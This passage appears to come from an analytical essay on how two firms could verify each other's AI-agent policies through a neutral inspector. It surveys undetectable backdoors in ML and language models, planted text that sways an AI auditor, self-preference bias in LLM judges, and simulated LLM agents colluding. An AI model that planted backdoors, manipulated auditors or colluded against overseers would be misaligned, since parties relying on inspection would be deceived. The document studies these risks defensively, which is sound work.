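A more worrying limit comes from cryptography and applies to models with finite inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter an application very slightly so that the classifier approves it. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this classifier from one an honest company would have trained.

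They prove two versions. In the first, the company can add such a backdoor to any model, and the trigger depends on a digital signature that nobody can forge without the key. A tester who can only feed inputs to the model and read its answers cannot, with any realistic amount of testing, find even one input on which its answer differs from the clean model's.

In the second version, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data, and still can't tell that the model was tampered with. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. This version covers two simple methods, in which the network's inner features are random and only the final layer learns. It does not cover the training of large language models. Both versions assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, as cryptographers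 routinely do.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the second version to any training method followed by obfuscation, a step that scrambles the network while preserving what it computes. The paper also adapts the idea to language models. The extension needs stronger assumptions, including that a powerful form of obfuscation exists. The result compares the backdoored model with an honest model that has also been obfuscated, so in practice the firms can get round it by having the inspector refuse to examine any obfuscated model.

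In the pump deal, B could have planted the backdoor, and the trigger could arrive in an ordinary-looking message from B's staff. Testing B's agent on invented fault reports would never set off the backdoor. The inspector can make such a backdoor much harder to plant by requiring B to use a published model from a company that neither firm controls, and by comparing its fingerprint with the published one. If the fingerprints match, B hasn't tampered with the weights, and A has to trust the model's maker instead. A gate on the reports helps even more, because it blocks any report from going to sales, whatever has triggered the agent.

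### Catching or removing backdoors anyway

Goldwasser and her co-authors suggested partial remedies in the 2022 paper. If the training method is standard, the trainer could prove that it ran the method correctly, using random numbers that someone else supplied. This takes far more computation than ordinary training and doesn't help when the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise. A signature-based backdoor can survive further training by the customer. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger alters the input.

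The later paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task than detecting a backdoor in a function. The defender only has to judge whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. The attacker picks the original function, a trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker then alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger and almost nowhere else. With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always succeeds if the fraction of inputs affected is small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* measures how flexible the class of functions is. With realistic computing power, the defender succeeds for any class that is efficient to learn but, under strong cryptographic assumptions, fails for general circuits of moderate size.

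The result depends heavily on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues say that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker chose the trigger, and B would choose its own trigger. Their result is probably more useful to a firm worried that a supplier's model has been tampered with than to A.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove backdoors without first detecting them. Its simplest example is an adding program that gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, one picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it to add the two results. Because every input to the program is now random, an attacker who corrupted particular inputs can't target this sum. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. The method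 requires the right answer to have a simple mathematical structure, such as a nearly linear function, which is missing when the question is whether a particular engineer should receive a particular report.

The newest reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), considers backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training examples, which mark the inputs that are triggers. If training on these examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, anyone with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was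 cryptographically hard.

This result would help A if B could customise its model only by sending labelled examples to a provider's training service. Even then, it doesn't cover an attacker who tailors the training texts to the secret, edits the weights or controls the randomness. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which the inspector of B's policy would have to get from testers or an earlier leak.

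### An auditor in a box

Checking most commitments will need some judgement, and an AI model is now the cheapest judge. *Auditor-in-a-Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing* (2026) describes how two parties who distrust each other could use one. They first agree on and sign a plan that lists the inputs, the outputs, and each step of the computation, including every prompt. An open model, whose weights anyone can download, then runs inside an attested TEE. A related paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, adds that both parties must sign again for any change of scope.

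For the pump firms, the plan might have the model read B's code, instructions and permissions and check whether any process that reads A's reports can write to an account outside the agreed list. B encrypts its files so that only the box can open them. A short ordinary program then releases a single bit, pass or fail, so no more than one bit per run can leave by that route, however badly the model behaves. This limit protects B's secrets but does not make the bit correct.

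The post mainly considers false fails, which it calls false positives because its classifier flags danger. It argues that a mistaken flag implies that exonerating evidence exists, so the accused party should have a limited time to produce it. B could appeal by making a minimal change to its data that removes the flag, or by proposing a second question whose answer would clear B. The box evaluates both kinds of appeal using prompts that both sides have signed.

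Suppose the model fails B because B's agent can write to an account called "presales", which actually belongs to a team of engineers. B could appeal by having the box check whether anyone with access to that account can also open the customer contact list, which would produce real evidence. B could also rename the account and run the check again, but this is dangerous because renaming would remove the flag even if salespeople did read the account. The post's example of a minimal change, correcting a typo, is harmless, but the firms would need to rule out changes that alter only a label.

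The post argues that the inspector can use a stricter classifier because appeals can clear honest parties. This works only if appeals rarely clear cheating policies. Suppose a strict model passes 70% of honest policies and 1% of cheating ones, and appeals rescue five in six of the honest policies that failed. The inspector then passes 95% of honest policies, as before. But if appeals also rescue more than about 4% of the cheating policies that failed, the overall false-pass rate rises above 5%. Cheating firms have every reason to appeal, so the appeals process needs to be tested against cheating policies as thoroughly as the first check.

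An innocent B may have no short piece of evidence to prove it, because B promised that something never happens. The post separates proof that a stated process is running from proof that nothing else is going on. For the second, it relies on a human auditor who returns periodically to look around.

A public ledger discourages firms from trying repeatedly for a pass. It records each plan, signature, verdict, appeal and rejection, along with a brief reason for each successful appeal, and nobody can delete an entry. An honest firm's record would show an occasional correction, while a firm that kept trying until it passed would leave a string of rejections, which A could treat as a reason to walk away. A's cut-off has to be strict, though, because if each appeal works like a fresh submission, allowing even one lowers the 63% threshold to 8.6%, and allowing two lowers it to about 0.5%.

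So far, the prototype has shown only that sample plans can run from start to finish in a real TEE. In the sample audit, a laboratory learns only what share of a user's chats concern work. But anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data, and no hostile party has yet tried to break the system.

### A judge that both sides can practise against

The ledger records only what happens inside the box, but the model inside is public. B can download it, give it the signed prompts, and try as many versions of its policy as it likes without leaving a trace. The post accepts this in its threat model. The firms want an open model so that each can examine it, and that access also makes private testing possible.

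In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues make the same point about their proposal to use a model as a trusted third party. In practice, full attestation limits the parties to open models, which let adversaries prepare deceptive inputs offline. They describe the guarantees as "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography, partly because ordinary language is too imprecise to define the right answer. They also assume that someone has already vetted the judging model for backdoors, which raises the same problem as the bank's classifier.

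B would find it harder to rehearse against a closed model, but both firms would then have to trust the model's owner. *Auditor-in-a-Box* offers two compromises. First, the plan can list several models and let trusted randomness choose one when the check runs. If the list has five models and B's policy fools two, it passes 40% of the time, which is below A's break-even rate of 47.5%. If it fools three, it passes 60% of the time, which is above that rate. Randomness helps less if the models share the same weaknesses. Second, each firm can put its own secret filter in front of the judge to look for attempts at manipulation. The filter can send out only a tiny amount of information. B cannot rehearse against a filter it has never seen, but A could misuse its filter by failing B for reasons unrelated to the promise.

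Whichever they choose, B should hand over the fingerprint of its policy before anyone draws the model, the test reports or the wording of the questions. If B learns the draw first, it can tailor its policy to that draw.

### How often AI judges err

The clearest recent figures for models that read policies come from the Python experiment of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. If their best model erred equally often in both directions, it would pass 12% to 16% of dishonest policies, and if half of all policies were honest, a policy that passed would have an 84% to 88% chance of being honest. A should sign if it considers only the inspection, but not once it adds its doubts about wording, binding, completeness and evidence. The policies tested were also short scripts that people had written to play a game, and nobody was trying to mislead the reader. Scrambling the names alone raised the error rate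 by nearly four points.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) comes closest to an inspector's real job. An AI auditor, designed to run in a TEE, reads private code and answers questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tried it on the code behind 21 published computer-science papers, asking whether each codebase had five properties that its paper described. He also gave the auditor the wrong codebase for a paper, and he reports that it told the two apart. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the wrong codebase wasn't written to resemble the right one, whereas a cheating pump agent would resemble an honest one in almost every line.

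Letting the judge answer "unsure" is a good idea for the pump deal, because a judge that must choose between pass and fail will sometimes guess. The firms can agree to treat "unsure" as a fail.

Rowstron acknowledges that the owner of the code can plant text in it to sway the auditor. Because the auditor has to read the files to judge them, Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text out without making the audit worse. His design relies on a signed record that ties the verdict to every file the auditor read, so that B could not later deny what it had shown. The threat of exposure may deter a firm that worries about its reputation. But the detailed log is encrypted with a key that only the inspected party holds, so A would need B's cooperation, or a court, to find the planted text, and by then B's sales team would have had the reports for months.

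Better judges will reduce ordinary errors, but they may not close the gap. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study external filters that screen a model's inputs or outputs. They construct models for which no filter can recognise harmful requests if it runs much faster than the model. The request is hidden in a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing to solve, so the model has time to solve it and the filter doesn't. They also show that in some settings even an output filter with more computing time than the model can't tell harmful answers from safe ones.

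Ball and colleagues concede that their models are contrived. An inspector that reads a policy's code and weights also has more information than an outside filter, so the result applies most directly to an inspector that only runs B's agent on samples and observes its behavior. The result also implies a tradeoff in using an AI inspector. A weaker inspector may miss what a stronger agent can do, but Ball and colleagues note that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning, so the firms would have to ask the same questions about the inspector that they had asked about the agent.

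## Testing whether the inspector is neutral

An inspector is neutral if it makes each kind of error equally often on both firms' policies and has no stake in the outcome. A good overall error rate does not show neutrality, because nearly all the errors could still favour one firm. The firms can measure error rates only on test policies, and an inspector with something to gain may judge the real ones differently.

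Suppose the inspector passes 95% of honest policies from either firm, and half of all policies are honest. It passes 5% of A's cheating policies but 30% of B's. It is right about 89% of the time, as often as an inspector that passes 17.5% of cheating policies from both firms.

| Inspector | Who is deciding whether to sign | False-pass rate for the other firm | Chance that the other firm is honest after a pass | Expected gain from signing |
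|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted | A | 30% | 76% | 2.8 |
| Tilted | B | 5% | 95% | 8.5 |
| Even | Either firm | 17.5% | 84% | 5.3 |

The inspector's leniency towards B harms A, because A relies on the verdict about B. On the inspection alone, A would be 76% sure of B and should still sign, since it needs to be only two thirds sure. But A's doubts about wording, binding, completeness and evidence left it at best 73% sure of B even with a perfect check. Combining the two gives 73% of 76%, or about 56%, which is well short of what A needs. With the same doubts, B would be about 69% sure of A and would sign. An honest B can therefore lose the deal because the inspector is lenient towards it.

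The tilt also affects which firm is tempted to cheat. If each firm may submit twice, trying a cheating policy first is worth about 11.2 to B, compared with 10.0 for two honest attempts, but only 9.8 to A.

Wrongly failing one firm more often than the other does less to favour one side, because both firms lose the deal after any false fail. The imbalance matters more if the firms have agreed a charge for each fail, since the firm that is wrongly failed more often will pay the charge more often.

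Equal error rates for the two firms do not prove that the inspector is neutral. If it collects its fee only when both policies pass, it has a reason to go easy on both firms, and comparing its error rates for the two would not reveal this. If it passed 60% of cheating policies from each side, each firm would lose 1.6 on average by signing. A neutral inspector must therefore have no stake in whether the firms make a deal or in who gains from it.

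### Swapping the owners

To test whether the inspector favors one side, the firms can write a set of policies, some compliant and some with a known breach, and submit each one twice, once as A's and once as B's. Each policy is the same both times, so a consistent difference in pass rates must come from the inspector.

Comparing how often each firm's real policies pass would not show whether the inspector is neutral, because B's agents might simply be worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a study where four families of open language models judged one another's answers. When the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased and the Yi judge almost unbiased, but Qwen models also wrote the best answers. When they held the answers fixed and changed the judge,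 Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points.

Only cheating policies can produce false passes, so the test needs enough of them. At the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, about 35 cheating policies per side give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-pass rates of 5% and 30%. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% takes about 435 per side. For a 90% chance, the numbers rise to about 47 and 580. The firms could generate hundreds of policies automatically, but near-copies provide less evidence than policies that cheat in different ways.

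If the inspector passes 10% of B's cheating policies rather than 5%, A's overall confidence in B drops from about 69% to 66%, just below what A needs. A test the firms can easily afford will catch a large bias but could miss a small one that should change A's decision.

A name swap catches only bias that depends on the name. The inspector can still see B's choice of model and its engineers' habits in the files, and these could bias it too. To test for this, each firm can build the same list of behaviours, including the same breaches, in its own way. The policies are then no longer identical, so some of the difference in the inspector's results may reflect how well each firm hid the breaches.

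The order in which answers appear also affects judgments. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges reversed their choice in 55.4% of cases when the two answers switched positions. The inspector should therefore examine one policy at a time, in random order, with the test policies mixed in among real ones.

### Who pays and who appoints

Some of the best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the plant chooses and pays. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper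 audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, despite these rules.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement at a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and late in the second year the colleges took readings at a sample of those plants too.

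Auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, they reported 93% of plants within the limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 41% within the limit and 19% in that band. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

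Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. For the pump firms, this suggests that how they hire an inspector matters at least as much as finding an honest one.

About 44% of readings were actually over the limit, so auditors paid by the plants passed roughly 65% of the readings that should have failed. That rate is well above the 47.5% at which A stops gaining from the pump deal, and slightly above the 63% at which deliberate cheating becomes B's better option. The new arrangement cut the rate to roughly 12%, which is still more than the 9% or so that A can accept once it allows for its other doubts.

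Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A randomly assigned auditor can still take side payments if nobody repeats the readings, and repeating them does little if a lenient auditor wins the next contract. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

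The same trial also tested extra scrutiny without changing who paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, their report to the trial's funder, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe how the regulator raised its own inspections from two a year to four at a random half of plants. Its inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results. The researchers think the threat of punishment was too many steps away from the inspection. That weakness probably wouldn't apply to the pump deal, where a failed inspection stops the deal at once.

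If A and B each hired their own inspector, they would recreate Gujarat's old system, in which industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. It would be better for both to pay a fixed fee in advance into a shared account, draw the inspector at random from a list they both accept, and have another body recheck one verdict in five without warning. An inspector could still accept a one-off bribe if it were large enough.

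Drawing an inspector at random from a list does not remove dependence. B might commission fifty inspections a year for its other products while A commissions one, and an inspector that depends on B's business will not want to annoy B. Suppose one of the five inspectors on the list depends on B in this way and passes 65% of B's cheating policies, while the other four pass 5%. A random draw gives an average false-pass rate of 17%, and A expects to gain 5.4 from signing. If B picked the dependent inspector, A would expect to lose 2.2.

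### Who owns the inspector

The firms can ask who pays an inspector and who chose it, but finding out who owns it may be much harder. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments for decades, and its customers bought from it partly because they thought a Swiss company would be neutral. According to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that they could read customers' messages. Swissinfo puts the number of customer countries at more than 100, and SwissCommunity's *The CIA used a Swiss company to spy on over 100 countries* says that the agencies eavesdropped on 148.

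The Washington Post and the public broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG in February 2020. Schneier on Security's *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) noted that people in the field had long known about the rigged machines, but that the documents were new. Swiss oversight had not protected the customers. Electrospaces' *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the summary of a parliamentary inquiry, which found that Swiss foreign intelligence had known of the ownership since 1993. The service used that knowledge to decrypt foreign communications and did not tell the responsible minister.

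A swap test would probably have missed this. India and Pakistan both bought the machines, and a comparison between them might have shown no favouritism, because the bias favoured two agencies that were not customers. Similarly, an inspector secretly owned by firm C, a third pump maker, could judge A and B fairly and still give C both their policies. The firms therefore need to ask what stake everyone behind the inspector has, including parties with no role in the deal.

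Reputation doesn't solve the problem either, because the inspector's secret owner may not be the one whose reputation suffers. Swissinfo reported that after the revelations, Swiss newspapers worried about the country's credibility as a mediator, although the CIA and the BND had done the rigging. The firms can ask for a declaration of ownership, with a large penalty if it is false, but they shouldn't rely on it much. Evidence they can check themselves is safer, but someone may have secretly altered the hardware that produced it.

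### Who built the judge

If the inspector is an AI, its model may come from the same developer as the model inside one of the agents. Language models that act as judges often favour text written by models from their own developer.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came closest to measuring what the pump firms need to know. They asked each of twelve models whether programs written by the twelve would pass 5,685 specific tests, and they could check the answers by running the programs. They then compared each model's false-pass rate on its own programs with its rate on programs by unrelated models.

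OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing program if it had written the program itself. To check whether GPT-5's mistakes were harder to spot, the researchers compared programs of similar difficulty. The ratio stayed between about 7 and 15 in three of four groups, and the bias disappeared in the easiest group. Other judges were much less biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own failing programs, and the largest Qwen model showed no bias towards its own.

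Suppose the inspector wrongly passes 1% of A's cheating policies but 20% of B's, because B's agent uses the same model as the inspector. Signing is then worth 4.8 to A and 9.7 to B, even though the inspector is right more than 90% of the time.

Newer models have the bias too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers have not finished their physician review, so these figures compare each judge only with the other models, and doctors may rank the answers differently.

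Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the gap. On the 200 questions that the models judged both ways, the gap was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the scoring criteria also made almost no difference. The inspector could therefore favour B without knowing which firm it was judging.

Researchers disagree about the cause of this bias. Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this cut the bias by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found that the bias was much more closely related to a judge's ability to recognise its own output and to the length of the text than to predictability. If style is the cause, changing the model inside B's agent may not remove the bias, because B's engineers may have written the agent's code with help from the inspector's model.

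Not every study finds self-preference, and a few judges are harsher on their own model or family. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports no self-preference between judges from two families under a strict scoring guide, though it used only one model from each. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge scored its own about 3 points lower than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while the small Llama 3 8B marked its own down. The firms can't assume which way a particular judge is biased, so they have to test the model they plan to use.

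The firms also have to test the inspector on the type of verdict it will give. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. An inspector built on Terra might look harsh or lenient towards its own model family, depending on whether the firms looked at scores or rankings. The pump deal depends on a pass-or-fail verdict, so the false-pass rate is the right measure.

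The easiest precaution is to choose an inspector from a model family that neither agent uses. If all three share a family, the inspector's errors may affect both firms equally, but it may be too lenient with both. Using an outside family is an imperfect solution because developers sometimes train their models on other models' output, and Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree.

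### When parties inspect each other

The parties could also give up on neutrality and inspect each other, as they do in most two-party arms-control agreements. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) counted 99 inspection mechanisms in 31 agreements for *Who Watches?*, a short research project published by Uppsala University. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty inspected in 26% and an existing outside body in 21%.

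Mutual inspection is appealing when there are only two sides, because each uses its own inspectors and needn't worry that they secretly favour the other. Each side also has something to lose if it abuses its access. With many parties, mutual inspection takes a lot of resources, and weaker parties may not have inspectors of their own.

Institutions ran only 21% of all mechanisms, but they carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which look into a suspected breach. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters most between adversaries. That is plausible, but 13 cases is a small sample, and the data cover which arrangements states accepted, not which ones caught more cheating.

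The pump firms can't fully copy the two-party model, because inspecting B's policy would show A exactly what B refuses to disclose. But they can split the job in a way suggested by the arms-control data, where parties that inspected each other tended to get close access to particular items, while institutions got access to wider areas. A's engineers could examine the gate that controls the fault reports and phone a sample of people on B's staff list, while a third party examines the policy. A would then need a neutral inspector only for the part it can't see.

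A's engineers could also fail B unfairly. In the pump deal, A has little reason to want this, because A and B each lose 10 from a false fail. The risk is greater if A wants an excuse to leave the deal or to see more of B's systems.

### Rules for auditors of AI developers

Companies that build AI models face the same questions about who should check them. *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (Digital Watch, 2026) reports on a February 2026 panel at which Shana Mansbach of the think tank Fathom proposed a market of "independent verification organisations" authorised by governments. Regulators would set the outcomes, such as child safety or data privacy, and the organisations would test whether AI systems achieve them. Courts would presume that a company that passed had taken proper care, though its opponents could try to rebut this. Mansbach expects competition between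 verifiers to produce better tests.

Competition had the opposite effect in Gujarat, where the auditors also held government certificates. Plants could choose their auditors, so auditors competed on price and leniency. If AI developers choose and pay their verifiers, Fathom's market could fail in the same way, and the legal protection would make a lenient report even more valuable. Random assignment and fixed pay would be compatible with the rest of the proposal, and verifiers could still compete for a place on the list and for accuracy bonuses.

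The EU's AI Act already requires the outside bodies that certify certain high-risk AI systems to be independent of the system's provider and of its competitors, and it bars them from consulting work that could compromise their judgement. The rule on competitors would exclude an inspector that firm C owned, if anyone discovered the ownership. But where the Act requires an outside body, it generally lets the provider choose which one, so providers can still shop around.

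Judging by financial auditing, this part seems the hardest to change. Duflo and colleagues describe how the United States put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body in 2002 and restricted the other services they could sell to their clients. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. The pump firms have an easier task, because they only need each other's agreement to write random assignment and a shared fee into their contract.

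## Working out what it would cost to buy the inspector

Paying the inspector a fixed fee from a shared account gives it no reason to lie, but doesn't deter it from taking a bribe. Whether B can buy a pass depends on how much the pass is worth to B and how much the inspector would lose by selling it.

If A is honest, submitting an honest policy is worth 9.5 to B, as before. A cheating policy with a guaranteed pass earns B 15, so B will pay up to 5.5 for the guarantee. An inspector that cares only about money will refuse if

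*p* × *L* > 5.5,

where *p* is the chance that the false pass comes to light and *L* is what the inspector then loses. *L* includes its bond, which is money it forfeits if someone proves a report false, and the profit on future work that it would no longer get. If *p* is 10%, *L* must exceed 55.

The 10% is an assumption, and it may be too high, because A might notice nothing except a lost customer. At 1%, the inspector would need to have more than 550 at stake. The firms can raise *p* themselves. If a separate body rechecks one verdict in five and catches 95% of the false passes it rechecks, *p* is 19% and a loss of 29 is enough. Paying for rechecks may therefore work better than demanding a larger bond.

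B may also pay a larger bribe once the inspector has found a breach. If a fail is final, B gets 0 from a fail and 15 from a pass, so it would pay up to 15, and *L* would have to exceed 150. If B can resubmit an honest policy, it can still get 9.5 that way, so it would pay only up to 5.5. Making fails final stops firms from resubmitting until they pass, but it increases the bribe they would pay.

### One inspector and a thousand deals

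A popular inspector could sell many passes, and the loss needed to deter it depends on how the frauds are discovered. In the table, each pass is assumed to sell for 5.5.

| False passes sold | Loss needed if all come to light together (10% chance) or not at all | Loss needed if each has its own 10% chance and one discovery exposes all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 10 | 550 | 84 |
| 100 | 5,500 | 550 |
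| 1,000 | 55,000 | 5,500 |

With 1,000 separate chances of discovery, somebody will almost certainly find at least one fraud, so a bond just over the 5,500 the inspector collected is enough to deter it. If the frauds share a single secret, such as a phrase that makes an AI inspector pass anything, the inspector has a nine in ten chance of keeping everything, so the bond must exceed 55,000. Honest firms pay for the larger bond. If capital costs 5% a year and the inspector handles 1,000 deals a year, a bond of 5,500 adds about 0.28 to the cost of each deal, and a bond of 55,000 adds 2.75.

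Honest mistakes make it hard to use the smaller bond. Suppose 1,000 policies arrive, half of them cheat, and an honest inspector passes 5% of the cheats. It will make about 25 false passes, and if each has a 10% chance of discovery, there is a 93% chance that at least one is discovered. A rule that takes the whole bond after one false pass would ruin nearly every honest inspector.

It is better for the first discovery to trigger a recheck of all the other passes. An inspector that sold hundreds would stand out, but one that sold ten would have about 35 false passes instead of 25, and roughly one honest inspector in thirty would do that badly by chance. A dishonest inspector could earn up to 55 this way with little risk, unless the firms can prove the payments.

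### Paying for honest reports

The standard economic theory of bought supervisors comes from Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. A principal wants good work from an agent and hires a supervisor who can see more of that work. In the pump deal, A is the principal, B is the agent, and the inspector is the supervisor. (B is also A's principal when the inspector examines A.)

Tirole (1985), the working paper behind the article, gives the example of an engineer who samples a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If hidden payments are impossible, the principal can get the truth by paying the engineer a fixed wage. If the worker can pay the engineer secretly, the two do best to make whichever report earns them the most together and split the gain. In that case, if the principal can see only that the pieces arrived, the engineer's reports are worthless. The principal can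 do better if it later observes something linked to the true quality and ties the engineer's pay to it, as a bond does.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to take forms other than money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French state organisations usually sided with their workers. B's engineers could likewise offer the inspector's staff favours or future jobs, which would involve no suspicious bank transfer.

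A can use the same reasoning to set a reward for catching cheats. Suppose the inspector has found a breach, a fail is final, and nobody will ever discover a false pass. B and the inspector together gain 15 from a pass, so A must offer the inspector at least 15 for a fail. This is worth paying because a false pass would cost A 20. A reward of 15 is enough only if A pays all of it. If B paid it as a fine, B would lose exactly what the inspector gained, and the two would still do better with a pass. If both firms funded it equally, it would have to be at least 30.

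Such a reward is expensive when cheating is common. If one policy in ten breaks the promise, A pays about 1.4 per inspection on average, out of an average gain of about 8.5. If half do, A pays 7.1, more than the 4.3 it gains. A pays less if the reward deters cheating, but it still pays whenever the inspector finds an accidental leak.

The inspector must also be unable to invent breaches, or it would collect the reward for failing honest firms. *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) restates this condition in Tirole's published model, where the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. The pump firms can approximate this by requiring every fail to come with a certificate, which is evidence that a simple program can check. Here the certificate would be the test report the inspector used and the message B's agent then sent to sales.

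Even an honest inspector will want a higher fee to accept the risk of pay that swings between rewards and forfeited bonds. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion*, found that the principal's cost of fighting collusion rises steadily with the supervisor's aversion to risk. In their model, the principal still always prefers to prevent collusion.

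B could also pay the inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from a bribe to misreport, and conclude that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. In the pump deal, it would be harder to prove than a false report because the inspector could truthfully say that it had found nothing. Hidden test policies with known breaches would expose an inspector that had stopped looking altogether, but not one that skipped only B's policy.

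### Rewarding whoever reports the bribe

The firms can also try to give B and the inspector a reason to report each other. Suppose each posts a deposit, and whoever first proves that the other agreed to a corrupt deal collects the other's deposit. The deal gives them 5.5 to share. If each deposit exceeds 2.75, at least one of them gains more by reporting than by going through with the deal, however they split the money. That threshold is far below 55 because the people who have the evidence now have a reason to produce it.

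*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar scheme on groups of ten simulated agents, each run by a language model. Between two and five of them could collude to monopolise tasks or block the others. Every agent posted a deposit, and an agent that reported its partners before they did any damage received their deposits. An agent that made a false accusation lost a deposit of its own.

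With no deposit, the agents always colluded. When the models' randomness setting was zero, a deposit of 1,000, ten times the payment for a task, ended collusion among agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ending it among DeepSeek-V3.2 agents took 2,000. At the highest randomness setting, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero in every model. The scheme also depended on anonymity and rewards. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63% to 85% when its partners could identify whoever reported them. Without a reward for reporting, the rate climbed back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000, despite the very high penalty.

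That experiment had no inspector, and Liu and colleagues assume that the manager who judges the reports is honest. The pump firms would need someone they trust to decide whether a bribe took place, and B could try to bribe that person too.

### When reputation can replace a bond

An inspector with plenty of future work may not need a bond. Suppose it makes a profit of 1 on each inspection and would lose its next 100 inspections if a false pass were discovered. That loss of 100 is well above the 55 it must stand to lose. Now suppose A and B, or two larger firms, bring it a deal with payoffs twenty times as high. A certain pass is now worth 110 to a cheat, so the inspector must stand to lose more than 1,100. Its future profits are still 100, so it needs a bond of more than 1,000 for that deal.

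If the inspector's fees rise with the stakes and both keep growing, the value of its reputation can keep pace with the bribes it might be offered. The risk is greatest on the largest deal the inspector ever expects to handle, when the bribe is highest and it has less future income to lose. This is the last-mile betrayal that Reid and colleagues describe. The firms should therefore base the bond on the size of the current deal and be wary of an inspector that plans to close or sell its business.

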